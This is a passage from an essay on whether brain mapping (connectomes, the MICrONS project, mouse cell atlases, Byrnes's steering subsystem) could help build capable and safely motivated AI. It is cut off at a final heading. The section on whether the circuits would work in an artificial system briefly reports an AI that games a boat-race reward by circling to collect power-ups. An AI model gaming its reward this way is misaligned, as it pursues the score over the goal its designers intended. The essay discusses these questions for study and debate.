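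A complete list would also have to cover structures outside the cortex. The basal ganglia seem to be heavily involved in making decisions and learning from reward, the thalamus in routing information over long distances, and the hippocampus in memory and navigation. Even if intelligence depends on "20 or 30" fundamental processes, Marblestone would call that a small number, because neuroscientists could hope to understand all of them and how they interact. The figure is a guess, and nobody could check it in 2016 because, as Marblestone pointed out, there were no detailed connectomes comparing different cortical areas.

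Thirty samples of a cubic millimetre each would still amount to less than a thirty-thousandth of a human brain. But sampling this way assumes that each process fits inside a cubic millimetre, and some probably don't. In one leading account, people hold a rule in mind and apply it to new cases using loops between the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and the basal ganglia, deep inside it. A small block cut from either end would contain only half of the mechanism, with many axons severed.

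### The case for a diverse cortex

Marblestone had argued against uniformity two years earlier in *The atoms of neural computation* (Marcus, Marblestone and Dean, 2014). The three wrote that neuroscientists still did not agree on whether a canonical circuit existed, nearly four decades after one was proposed. They suggested that the cortex contains many different building blocks, rather like the basic instructions of a microprocessor. A longer companion piece, *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014), lists ten candidates, including working memory, putting events in sequence, and variable binding, which means linking a placeholder such as "subject" to whatever word fills it in a sentence.

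The companion piece also explains why the rerouting experiments prove less than people often think. They involved only the primary sensory areas, which might well share a design for recognising patterns even if the rest of the cortex doesn't. The rerouted auditory cortex kept some of its original properties, and the resulting vision had defects. As of 2014, nobody seemed to have published a successful attempt to send visual signals to a very different area, such as the prefrontal cortex.

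The cortex varies considerably between regions. Among the classes of inhibitory cells that researchers compared, about 75 percent of those in the primary visual cortex contain the protein parvalbumin, whereas the largest group in the prefrontal cortex, about 45 percent, contains a different protein, calretinin. The main excitatory cells of the prefrontal cortex have up to 23 times as many spines, the tiny bumps that receive most excitatory synapses, as those in primary visual areas. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex weaken briefly when used repeatedly, but some in the frontal cortex strengthen, which may help keep activity going after a stimulus ends.

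These differences may amount to different algorithms or just different settings of one algorithm. Byrnes would call most of them settings. But the distinction is blurry, because some model circuits pick out the largest of their inputs at one setting and perform a different operation at another. However many anatomical differences researchers list, they can't settle the question without knowing what the circuits compute.

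Marcus and his co-authors raise a subtler possible problem for sampling. Cells might have the same shapes and positions throughout the cortex while local rules determine their final connections. In one area, cells with a molecular tag might connect to cells with a matching tag. In another, cells that look identical might adjust their synapses according to activity. Electron microscopy would show the resulting connections but not the tags, so researchers could apply a rule from one area to another where it doesn't hold.

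Byrnes argues that a single algorithm could produce all ten computations. He imagines a cortex full of small predictive models that can combine. For the sentence "You jump", one model recognises "you" and predicts a noun, another recognises "jump" and predicts a verb, and a third predicts that a noun will come before a verb. Together they represent the sentence without special machinery for variable binding. Byrnes only sketches this argument, and he admits he hasn't looked closely at several of the computations. Still, Marcus and his co-authors attribute two of the ten, routing information and adjusting the strength of signals, to many cortical areas, which fits a uniform cortex at least as well as a diverse one.

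Another of their arguments, that uniform architectures such as deep learning had made little progress in reasoning and language, was plausible in 2014 but no longer holds. Large language models, which stack many copies of the same kind of layer, now do both. A repetitive architecture can therefore support very different abilities if it learns from enough data, though this doesn't show whether the cortex works this way.

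### What the size of the genome implies

Zador gives a different reason to expect general rules, which is that the genome is far too small to hold a list of the brain's connections.

To specify where a synapse goes, the list has to pick out one neuron from all those in the brain. Each bit of information halves the number of candidates, so choosing one neuron from 86 billion takes log₂(8.6 × 10¹⁰), or about 36 bits. Nobody knows the number of synapses precisely. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* gives it as trillions, "if not hundreds of trillions". If there are 1.7 × 10¹⁴, the full list needs

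1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 36 ≈ 6.1 × 10¹⁵ bits,

which is about 0.8 petabytes, or 800,000 gigabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each carries at most 2 bits, and the whole genome holds no more than about 0.75 gigabytes. That is roughly a million times too little, even if the genome did nothing except wire the brain.

Zador uses rounder figures, 10¹⁴ synapses and 37 bits each, which give a gap of about 600,000-fold. The conclusion doesn't depend on the details. The list could be shortened because most neurons connect mainly to others nearby, but even if each neuron's possible partners were limited to 100,000 neighbours, specifying each connection would still take about 17 bits, and the list would shrink only by about half. Recording the strength of each synapse would make it longer again.

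The genome must therefore contain something much more compact than a wiring diagram. Zador describes it as a set of rules for wiring the brain during development. A short rule can specify a very large network. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a 2024 follow-up, treats the genome as a lossy compression of the brain's wiring, like a small image file that keeps the main features of a photograph and discards the rest. In this model, the lack of space favours simple, reusable circuit patterns, which are the kind engineers want.

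The roundworm is a poor test of Zador's argument because its genome doesn't need to compress the wiring into general rules. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so a complete list of its connections would take only about 7 kilobytes, which a genome could easily hold.

One percent of the human genome is about 7.5 megabytes, enough for the text of around ten novels. That leaves room for many special rules for particular areas, so the calculation does not show that the cortex is uniform. Marcus and his co-authors point out that evolution often copies a structure and then modifies the copies. Marblestone uses the hand and the foot as a comparison, since they clearly share a plan but are not interchangeable.

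The calculation also doesn't show that an adult brain is simple, because the limit applies only to what an animal inherits, and the animal then spends its life learning. Rat pups start forming a map of their surroundings the first time they explore outside the nest, which suggests that the ability is innate, but they have to learn the places on the map. Zador calls the inherited part "scaffolding", and in an adult's connectome it is mixed with what the animal has learned.

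A compact plan can also be hard to recover. One of Zador's examples of a short rule is an instruction to find the network that plays the board game Go as well as possible. The instruction fits in one sentence, but someone who had only the finished network's millions of connection strengths, and had never heard of Go, might never guess it.

### MICrONS

The largest attempt to apply the sampling idea was Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS), the programme Vogelstein was advertising. IARPA's *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS) Program* (2015) describes the programme's aim as a revolution in machine learning through "reverse-engineering the algorithms of the brain". IARPA wanted software that could learn from a single example, group unlabelled items and make sense of a cluttered scene about as well as a person. Vogelstein had intelligence work in mind, where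 an analyst may have only one picture of something or a record of only one cyberattack of its kind.

Vogelstein thought neuroscientists knew a fair amount about single neurons and about regions containing hundreds of thousands or millions of them, but much less about circuits of hundreds to tens of thousands, where he expected to find the brain's algorithms. In Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"* (2016), he explained that turning a theory of the brain into working code requires millions of choices, and that engineers mostly guess. A map of real circuits could narrow those choices to the ones consistent with the brain.

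The plan was to alternate between biology and software for five years, in three phases. Teams would study the cortex, write algorithms based on what they learned, and use the algorithms' failures to choose their next experiments. In the first phase they would have to rely on existing research. Each phase would end with a test of the software, first on judging how similar things are, then on generalising and classifying, and finally on recognising something despite changes in its appearance. According to *MICrONS QA 6*, IARPA's answers to applicants' questions, the agency also planned to assess the algorithms' "neural fidelity", since a program that scored well but had nothing to do with the brain would not serve the project's purpose.

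Three teams took part, with different methods:

- David Cox at Harvard planned to record activity in rats as they learned to recognise objects. Jeff Lichtman's laboratory would then map a cubic millimetre of the same tissue with electron microscopes.
- Andreas Tolias at Baylor College of Medicine worked with Clay Reid at the Allen Institute and Sebastian Seung at Princeton on a similar plan for mice.
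- Tai Sing Lee at Carnegie Mellon and George Church at Harvard's Wyss Institute proposed to label each neuron with its own genetic barcode and join the barcodes across synapses, so that a sequencing machine could read out the connections. Nobody had ever made this work.

Two of the main participants in the debate over sampling also helped try it. Zador and Marblestone both worked on the barcoding project, according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory.

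The mathematician David Mumford, Lee's former supervisor, was not involved in MICrONS. Scientific American quotes him calling the planned recordings "real progress" but doubting that researchers could transfer what they learned to artificial networks.

By 2020, IARPA's *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)* page listed Harvard, Baylor, Princeton and the Allen Institute as the main contractors, with no mention of Carnegie Mellon or the Wyss Institute. The dataset that made the programme famous came from the Baylor, Allen and Princeton team.

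### One mouse, recorded and then mapped

To make the dataset in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) started with a mouse whose excitatory neurons produced a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active. At Baylor, they held the mouse's head still over a treadmill and showed it videos while a microscope recorded its visual cortex. They ran 14 sessions over about a week, each lasting about 84 minutes. Most of the footage came from films, sports videos and computer-generated scenes. They repeated six short clips ten times in each session to check that the neurons responded consistently.

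In all, they recorded about 76,000 neurons. They centred the recording on the point where the primary visual cortex meets three other visual areas, hoping to capture connections between areas as well as within them.

The team then sent the mouse to the Allen Institute, where technicians cut the tissue into almost 28,000 slices, each 40 nanometres thick. They watched the cutting machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, because losing several slices in a row would have broken the path of every axon that crossed the gap. Five electron microscopes spent about six months photographing the slices. At Princeton, software aligned the images, traced the cells and found more than half a billion synapses. In a check against hand-labelled samples, 96 percent of the synapses the software reported were real, and it found 89 percent of those present.

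To connect the two datasets, the team had to align recordings of glowing cells in a living brain with electron microscope images of grey outlines in dead tissue, which had changed shape during preparation. Experts picked out 2,934 landmarks they could recognise in both, mostly cell bodies and branching blood vessels. Software used these to warp one dataset onto the other, with an average error of 3.8 micrometres, less than the width of a typical cell body. People then used this alignment to match about 15,000 neurons by hand. Two automatic methods agreed on matches for nearly 30,000 neurons, and these matches agreed with the human choices 89 percent of the time.

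For example, one neuron has 1,412 output synapses, and the researchers traced 1,053 of them to a particular receiving cell. For 365 of those, they also matched the receiving cell to a recording of its activity. So they could see what the neuron responded to, which cells it contacted and what many of those cells responded to, all in the same animal. In 1979 Francis Crick had given this combination, a wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and the firing of its neurons, as an example of something it was no use asking for.

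The map is unfinished. By September 2024, people and software had made more than a million corrections, but only 1,433 neurons had proofread axons, some much more complete than others. An axon could need from 100 to 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 axon-extending edits a week. Reid told GeekWire (2025) that having people verify every connection would have to wait for better machine learning. Scientists can request proofreading of the cells they need through a continuing project.

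IARPA's part formally ended in July 2021, when the team made the data public, according to MICrONS Explorer's *About the MICrONS Project*. The main results came out in April 2025 in ten papers in *Nature* and related journals. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey et al., 2025), one of the ten, reports that neurons with similar responses preferentially connect to each other. For machine learning, IARPA's *MICrONS* summary reports pattern-recognition algorithms that handled noise better, a much narrower result than learning from a single example, which IARPA had set out to achieve.

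MICrONS succeeded as neuroscience and showed that researchers can record and map the same cubic millimetre, but it is an incomplete test of the sampling argument. The planned cycle between maps and software depended on getting the maps in time, and the main analyses of the wiring appeared almost four years after the programme had ended. All four areas in the sample are also visual. If they follow the same rules, that will support Vogelstein's cautious claim about a single sense, but it will provide very little evidence about the prefrontal cortex, where Marcus and his co-authors expect the biggest differences.

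### Does a map of the cortex show how it learns?

Suppose the cortex is uniform after all. Byrnes, who thinks it more or less is, still doubts that more mapping would do much to reveal its learning algorithm. In machine-learning terms, he argues, someone who measures the connections in an adult cortex is mainly measuring trained parameters, and gets only indirect evidence of the procedure that produced them. Scientists have already written a huge number of papers on the structure of the cortex and mapped a cubic millimetre of it, so he expects little extra benefit from mapping more. (He doesn't regret this, since he would prefer that nobody work out the cortex's learning algorithm soon.)

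This is the most serious objection to sampling, because it applies even if the supporters are right about regularity. Engineers want to know the method a cortex uses to learn to represent anything, more than how one mouse's cortex came to represent the videos it saw.

In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put a version of the objection to Marblestone. Patel compared a connectome to a language model's weights, and pointed out that nobody learned the model's architecture or training method from its weights. Marblestone agreed that trying to explain every learned circuit would be hopeless. A network can learn patterns so complicated that its inner workings have no short description, but we can still explain how it came about by describing its architecture, learning rule, goal and training data. Marblestone wants to describe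 the brain in the same terms, and thinks of a connectome as "a huge number of additional constraints" on which description is right.

For example, a wiring map might rule out the textbook form of backpropagation in the cortex. In that form, error signals travel backwards through a network using the same connection strengths that carried the original signals forwards. If the cortex did this literally, its forward connections would need partners of matching strength running the other way. A good enough map would show whether they exist. If they didn't, researchers could turn to learning rules that need different wiring or only information available at the synapse itself.

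Marblestone also thinks a map is an efficient way to answer questions about wiring. Neuroscientists don't know, for instance, whether the prefrontal cortex connects to auditory areas the same way it connects to visual ones. They could spend years on separate experiments, or get many of the answers at once from a connectome.

The reply is right that trained parameters carry some information about training, and that with half a billion synapses even weak evidence adds up. But ruling out wrong hypotheses helps only if researchers have already thought of the right one, and quite different learning rules could produce similar wiring. Marblestone's example of prefrontal connections also requires a map much larger than a cubic millimetre. He would prefer to map an entire mouse brain, though he doubts that researchers need to map every neuron in a human one.

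The choice of animal and experiment probably matters more than the volume of tissue. The MICrONS mouse watched videos during its recording sessions. Cox's original plan to study rats while they learned to recognise objects came closer to the question of how a cortex learns. Mapping the same area in trained and untrained animals would come closer still, because researchers would know some of the experience that had shaped the wiring.

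## The case for mapping the innate reward circuits first

Byrnes objects to mapping more cortex because the map would mostly show what one animal has learned. This objection applies much less to parts of the brain that learn little, where genes determine most of the wiring and a map therefore shows the innate design. For this reason, Byrnes, Marblestone and Andrew Payne, who leads the brain-mapping organisation E11 Bio, think the most valuable tissue to map lies deep in the brain. This tissue includes the hypothalamus, which regulates drives such as hunger and thirst, and the brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord. They think these regions supply the signals that determine what the rest of the brain learns.

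Marblestone makes the general case in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. A learning system needs an architecture, a learning rule and training signals, the measures of success or error that guide learning. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have neglected training signals. They usually pick a mathematically simple one, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. Evolution may have produced a great many training signals, each suited to a particular brain area and stage of development, which could help explain how people learn so much from so little data. Marblestone told Patel that this is a hunch.

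### The learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes explains the division in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, a post he last revised in January 2026. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its learning rules and general layout are innate, but its connection strengths start out random, like those of an untrained artificial network. Its output is useless early in life, until experience adjusts the connections to support perception, planning and skilled movement.

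The steering subsystem is the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes compares its work to "business logic", a programmer's term for code that implements specific practical rules, such as which forms to attach to a tax return. One such rule might be that an animal that is short of food should feel hungry, get a reward for finding food, grow more slowly and become less sensitive to pain.

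Some innate rules work without any learning. Mice, for example, seem to have a brainstem circuit that makes them run from a dark shape expanding overhead, which often means that a bird is attacking. The steering subsystem needs its own visual system, the superior colliculus, to detect the shape, because the visual cortex learns its patterns from experience and the genome can't specify in advance which cortical neurons will come to represent it.

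Other innate rules produce rewards and other training signals for the learning subsystem. These rules explain how similar cortices can learn different things in different species. In Byrnes's deliberately simplified example, a human brainstem rewards high social status and a squirrel's rewards burying nuts. Survival and reproduction can't be the rewards because they come too late to teach a young animal. Marblestone argues that evolution instead supplied intermediate rewards for things like warmth, play and exploration.

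The division resembles the "triune brain", a discredited theory in which mammals added a reasoning brain on top of an old reptilian one, but it differs in two ways. Byrnes thinks the two subsystems are equally old. The earliest vertebrates had simple versions of both, and even fruit flies have a learning centre, called the mushroom body. He also thinks all motivation, including the wish to understand the universe, ultimately comes from the steering subsystem, so the division isn't between reason and base desire.

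### How innate drives could attach to learned ideas

Marblestone describes feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. The capacity for shame is innate, but no innate circuit could recognise an important scientist, because there were no scientists when those circuits evolved. The brain somehow has to connect an innate reaction to an idea learned within one lifetime.

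Byrnes proposes that "thought assessors" make the connection. These are circuits in the learning subsystem that predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. One of his best-developed examples is laughter, which many biologists think evolved to signal play:

1. An innate circuit triggers laughter when an animal detects signs of mild danger but is otherwise safe. Tickling and peekaboo both meet this condition in babies. Researchers have found such circuits in tickled rats.
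2. A thought assessor for laughter receives input from many neurons in the learning subsystem and predicts whether the innate circuit is about to fire.
3. What the innate circuit actually does corrects the prediction. Inputs that helped stay connected, and the others weaken.
4. In time, neurons that represent something more abstract, such as a friend's teasing, can activate the assessor. The steering subsystem can then produce laughter, and any reward that goes with it, even though nobody has been tickled.

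The steering subsystem receives only a signal that laughter usually follows in this kind of situation, so it never has to represent teasing. In the interview with Patel, Marblestone gives a similar account of fear. A person innately flinches at something small and dark skittering towards them. An assessor that has learned to predict the flinch can later respond to the word "spider", because its inputs include everything the cortex has learned about spiders.

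Byrnes suggests there may be hundreds or thousands of assessors, mostly in and around the striatum. One would estimate how rewarding a thought is overall, and others would predict particular reactions such as goosebumps or crying. The scheme would save space in the genome, which would need to specify only some crude cues and a way of learning from them.

### What the cell atlases show

The main anatomical evidence comes from counting types of neuron. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, review recent atlases of the mouse brain and use Byrnes's division to explain why the regions with the most neurons, such as the cortex and cerebellum, don't have the most types.

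They plot data from an atlas they helped make. For that atlas, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, collected cell nuclei from 92 locations in 55 mice and measured which genes were active in each of about 4.4 million nuclei. Software repeatedly divided the nuclei into smaller groups until it could no longer find at least three marker genes to separate them. This produced 4,998 groups, 97 percent of them neurons. To locate each cell type, the team measured gene activity across 101 thin slices of another mouse's brain. The midbrain had the greatest diversity, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, which form the lower brainstem.

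*A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) identifies 5,322 cell types in about 4 million cells, including 5,205 types of neuron. The main groups of neurons in the atlas show the same broad pattern.

| Neurons in the mouse brain | Types |
|---|---|
| Excitatory neurons of the neocortex, hippocampus and olfactory areas | 517 |
| Inhibitory neurons of those areas, the striatum and the pallidum | 1,051 |
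| Neurons of the hypothalamus and part of the amygdala | 1,404 |
| Excitatory neurons of the thalamus and neighbouring habenula | 148 |
| Excitatory, serotonin and dopamine neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain | 1,431 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum | 1,040 |

A few types belong to more than one row, so the rows add up to more than the total. The rows also don't match Byrnes's division exactly. For instance, the pallidum shares a row with the cortex, though Chen and Macosko assign it to the steering subsystem.

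Chen and Macosko describe a power law in which the number of neuron types in a region is roughly proportional to Nᵇ, where N is the number of neurons. They argue that b is less than 1 in the learning subsystem, where many more neurons bring few new types, and greater than 1 in the steering subsystem, where types increase faster than neurons.

They infer that the learning subsystem grows by repetition, much as engineers enlarge an artificial network by adding more of the same layers. This could explain how the human cortex became twice the size of a chimpanzee's in only about six million years, since no new parts had to evolve. The steering subsystem instead grows by diversification, because each new reflex or drive needs its own circuit. Even swallowing requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order and in coordination with breathing.

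Marblestone argues that an innate circuit needs its own cell types because the genome has to make one neuron connect to another without any help from learning. It most likely does this by giving the two neurons distinctive proteins that cause a synapse to form when the cells touch. In the cortex, by contrast, a few cell types can start with a generic pattern of connections, which experience then shapes.

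The counts fit this account well, but they mainly compare brain regions within one species, the mouse, so they can't show by themselves how either subsystem grew over evolutionary time.

### Why a sample may not be enough

Chen and Macosko conclude that researchers can't rely on shared circuit principles in the steering subsystem and will have to characterise thousands of cell types exhaustively. If they are right, the argument for sampling a cubic millimetre of cortex doesn't apply to the hypothalamus. A rule found in one patch of cortex may hold in the next, but studying the circuit for thirst may reveal very little about the circuit for parental care.

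Yao and colleagues found that a single area of cortex often contains more cell types than a single cluster of neurons in the hypothalamus or brainstem. The deep regions are more diverse overall because they have many small clusters, each with its own types. One cubic millimetre of cortex can therefore include many of the types found in other cortical areas, while a block from the hypothalamus misses most of those found elsewhere in the steering subsystem. Many of the deep types are also very rare. A type with 3,000 cells would make up only about one in 23,000 of a mouse's neurons.

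A map of the steering subsystem alone would be incomplete, because a reward signal's effect depends on where it goes, and thought assessors, if they exist, send their predictions back from the learning subsystem. Marblestone therefore wants whole-brain maps for small mammals, but for humans he would settle for the steering subsystem. Even that would be a huge job, because a tenth of a human brain, Byrnes's upper limit for the subsystem's size, has more than 200 times the volume of a mouse brain.

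### Five brains with different social instincts

Marblestone and Payne propose such a project in an essay for IFP, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. Their Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative would be a five-year, $150 million programme under the US National Science Foundation. They describe it as covering five species, but the list contains five brains from four:

- a male and a female laboratory mouse
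- a prairie vole, which forms monogamous pairs
- a tree shrew, which is highly territorial and more closely related to primates
- a naked mole-rat, which lives in colonies with an unusual degree of cooperation

The researchers chose animals with contrasting social instincts because they hope to learn how brains make cooperation rewarding. A circuit that all the animals share might be part of the basic mammalian design, while one that differs might help explain why voles bond and tree shrews defend territories. Comparing several animals also makes researchers less likely to mistake a peculiarity of the mouse for a general principle.

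In the first year, the organisation would install its microscopes and release a pilot map of about ten cubic millimetres. By the end of the second, it would publish a complete connectome of the male mouse, labelled with cell types and major neurotransmitters. In the third, it would label the reward circuits and build an online viewer for AI laboratories. In the fourth, it would add the other three species and invite alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, to search the maps for steering circuits. In the fifth, it would finish the data and open the facility to outside users.

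The project would use expansion microscopy and molecular barcodes, and check the results with an electron microscope. E11 Bio is developing this kind of technology, and Marblestone co-founded the organisation that launched E11 Bio, so both have a professional stake in the plan.

Five brains are enough to suggest hypotheses but too few to confirm them. The species differ in much more than their social lives. Naked mole-rats, for example, also live underground. With one animal per species, researchers might also mistake an individual difference for a species difference. This could happen even in innate circuits, since puberty, body fat and social dominance can all change them, as Chen and Macosko note. Follow-up experiments would have to show that a candidate circuit affects behaviour.

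### Cell types and reward functions

A region can have many cell types without having many reward functions. The steering subsystem also controls breathing, swallowing and other bodily processes, and the atlases don't show how many of its cell types help teach the cortex. The medulla's great diversity of cell types may have more to do with these bodily processes than with reward.

The cell types themselves are also uncertain. Chen and Macosko call those in the hypothalamus and brainstem highly distinct, but Yao and colleagues found that they resemble one another more closely than types in the cortex do, and warn that some groups in their atlas may not be true types. Some of the apparent diversity could therefore come from how finely the software divided the cells. Yao and colleagues also suggest a different evolutionary explanation, in which the deep regions have many specialised types because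 they handle ancient survival functions and have changed little, while types in the cortex and other upper regions have diversified faster.

Supporters can reply that Langlieb's team used different data and a different way of grouping cells and also found the greatest diversity in the midbrain, hindbrain and hypothalamus. A third atlas, *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain* (2023), also has more than 5,000 types, but adds less support because it shares Yao's classification. Yao and colleagues may even have undercounted the midbrain and hindbrain, where many large neurons didn't survive preparation.

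Experiments that manipulate cells provide better evidence about rewards. Chen and Macosko cite studies in which stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, nausea or a state resembling social isolation. Electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has caused despair, shame and reckless generosity in human patients. In Asterisk, Marblestone also cites work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which identified a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes isolation unpleasant and drives mice to seek company. So some of these cells contribute to motivation, though nobody knows what proportion.

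### Evidence for thought assessors

Thought assessors are a more speculative part of the theory. Marblestone himself says that it is "far from validated in its details" and that Byrnes hasn't fully worked out the biology or the algorithms.

Songbirds provide some of the most suggestive evidence. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond according to whether each note comes closer to the remembered song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, so it performs what it has learned without revising it. This shows that a brain can calculate a reward from something it has learned and change the calculation to suit the social situation. It doesn't show that the brain does so by predicting its own innate reactions, which is the distinctive part of Byrnes's proposal.

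Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body. This fits the idea of many separate training signals. A 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman also shows that a system can learn more complex concepts from simple innate cues. It treats whatever moves an object as a likely hand, learns to recognise hands, and then uses hands to work out where people are looking.

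A whole mouse connectome would allow a better test. If Byrnes is right, many steering circuits should have partner cells in or near the striatum. These cells should receive input from many parts of the cortex and a teaching signal from the steering circuit, and they should send their output back to that circuit. Finding many such loops would support the theory, and finding only one general reward signal would count heavily against it. Researchers would still need to record the partner cells' activity to show that the cells make predictions.

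### Would the circuits work in an artificial system?

Marblestone accepts that even a perfect understanding of human motivation might not transfer to a superhuman AI. An innate drive depends on a particular body and on an upbringing among people of roughly equal ability. Copying a human reward function could also copy its weaknesses, because human drives go wrong in new surroundings. Chen and Macosko point out that an appetite for energy-rich food once helped people survive but now leads many to eat too much sugar. They compare this with an AI that was supposed to win a boat race but learned to circle and collect power-ups because that scored more points.

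Supporters reply that they want to learn evolution's method rather than copy every drive. Engineers who knew how evolution ties kindness to learned ideas about other people might build something similar for a different kind of learner. The crucial question is how similar that learner would have to be. Byrnes expects developers to move from large language models to more brain-like systems that learn continuously and use a model of the world to plan for rewards. Marblestone acknowledges that if language models are enough for general intelligence, the theory has little relevance to AI safety. He also told Patel that a connectome would probably make little difference if AI transforms the world within a few years. He guessed that the transformation would take about ten years, which would leave time for a big, well-funded effort.

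### What would make AI more capable, and what would make it safer

Byrnes sorts the possible contents of an artificial steering subsystem into three groups. The first is whatever general intelligence requires, perhaps curiosity and a tendency to pay attention to people and language. The second is everything else in the human steering subsystem, including hunger, disgust, sympathy and guilt. The third is drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance.

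He puts social instincts in the second group because intelligence doesn't seem to require them. People he calls high-functioning sociopaths can understand science and ethics and carry out elaborate plans, but have little motivation to behave ethically. Developers could therefore build a very capable AI without knowing how sympathy works. They might well do so, because a reward for making money is easy to program and would work for a while.

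On this view, mapping the steering circuits would improve safety much more than capability. Engineers already know how to build curiosity into software and can easily write a program that detects human speech. Byrnes also thinks flexible intelligence depends on a very large learning subsystem. The telencephalon, roughly the cortex and striatum, makes up 87 percent of the brain in humans but only 45 percent in crocodiles and 22 percent in frogs. But the map would improve safety only if researchers worked out how the social drives operate and developers then chose to use them.

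Marblestone expects more benefit for AI capability. If people can learn from so little data because of specialised training signals, AI companies could use the same discoveries to train stronger systems. The likely benefit depends partly on the signal. One that directs a baby's attention to faces and voices could help an AI learn faster, whereas one that makes another person's pain unpleasant would mainly affect the AI's goals. The initiative would publish its findings on both, along with its map of each animal's cortex, though Byrnes would prefer that researchers understand the social drives first.

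## The case that AI needs no brain data

People who hold the fourth position think engineers don't need what emulation, tissue sampling or maps of the reward circuits would supply. General learning methods have improved for decades as computing power and data have grown, and on this view they will produce human-level AI before anyone finishes a brain map detailed enough to help.

### The bitter lesson

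The best-known statement of the argument is Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program with rewards), describes a pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Then progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from simpler methods that keep improving with more computation. The two methods that seem to improve without limit are search (trying huge numbers of possibilities) and learning.

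In chess, a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, with programs that combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton thinks the main reason is that computation keeps getting cheaper, so researchers who plan around today's computers overvalue clever shortcuts.

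Sutton's lesson is a weaker argument against tissue sampling than it first appears. He objects to "building in how we think we think", and a map of real neurons comes from measurement rather than introspection. He wants engineers to build in only general methods of discovery, and the cortex's learning rule, if researchers found it, might be one. The lesson is a stronger argument against copying a large collection of specialised circuits or rewards. Against emulation, it is mainly an argument about speed, since a copied brain could work but other methods might reach human-level AI first.

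Today's language models don't fit the lesson perfectly either. Sutton wants AI that can discover things as people do, rather than contain what people have already discovered, and language models begin by learning from an enormous amount of human writing. But they do show that one fairly simple method can produce very capable systems with enough data and computation.

### Where AI stood in late 2026

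On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns where a particular function equals zero, and mathematicians use it to estimate how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and proof as correct, after several independent programs had checked them.

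Few people expected this proof so soon. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Tao had also said that such a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. This one is so long and rough that mathematicians can't yet tell whether it contains either.

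Williams warns that the ability to prove theorems may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. Tests of paid work are more relevant to that worry, and one of them, the Remote Labor Index, consists of 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. When the index came out in October 2025, the best system scored 2.5 percent. Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, helped by better software around the model, reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos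 5.2*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, singles out its result on the index as a large and important gain over Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, tried to automate its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models scored 65 percent on average when graded by the standards Epoch applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In an earlier attempt by one of Epoch's researchers, AI had failed every task he gave it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a later test that added Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but none of the six models met Epoch's standard for an employee.

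Robotics is a more direct example of Sutton's pattern. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's results on RoboDojo, a test in which AI controls a simulated two-armed robot. Fable 5.2, a general model, beat most of the systems built specifically to control robots.

These systems, built without a connectome, are close to human level in some kinds of work and clearly below it in others. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can match most human experts in most of the intellectual work people do on computers, and judges Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there. That definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and, as Mollick says, most actual jobs.

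### Ideas that passed between brains and machines

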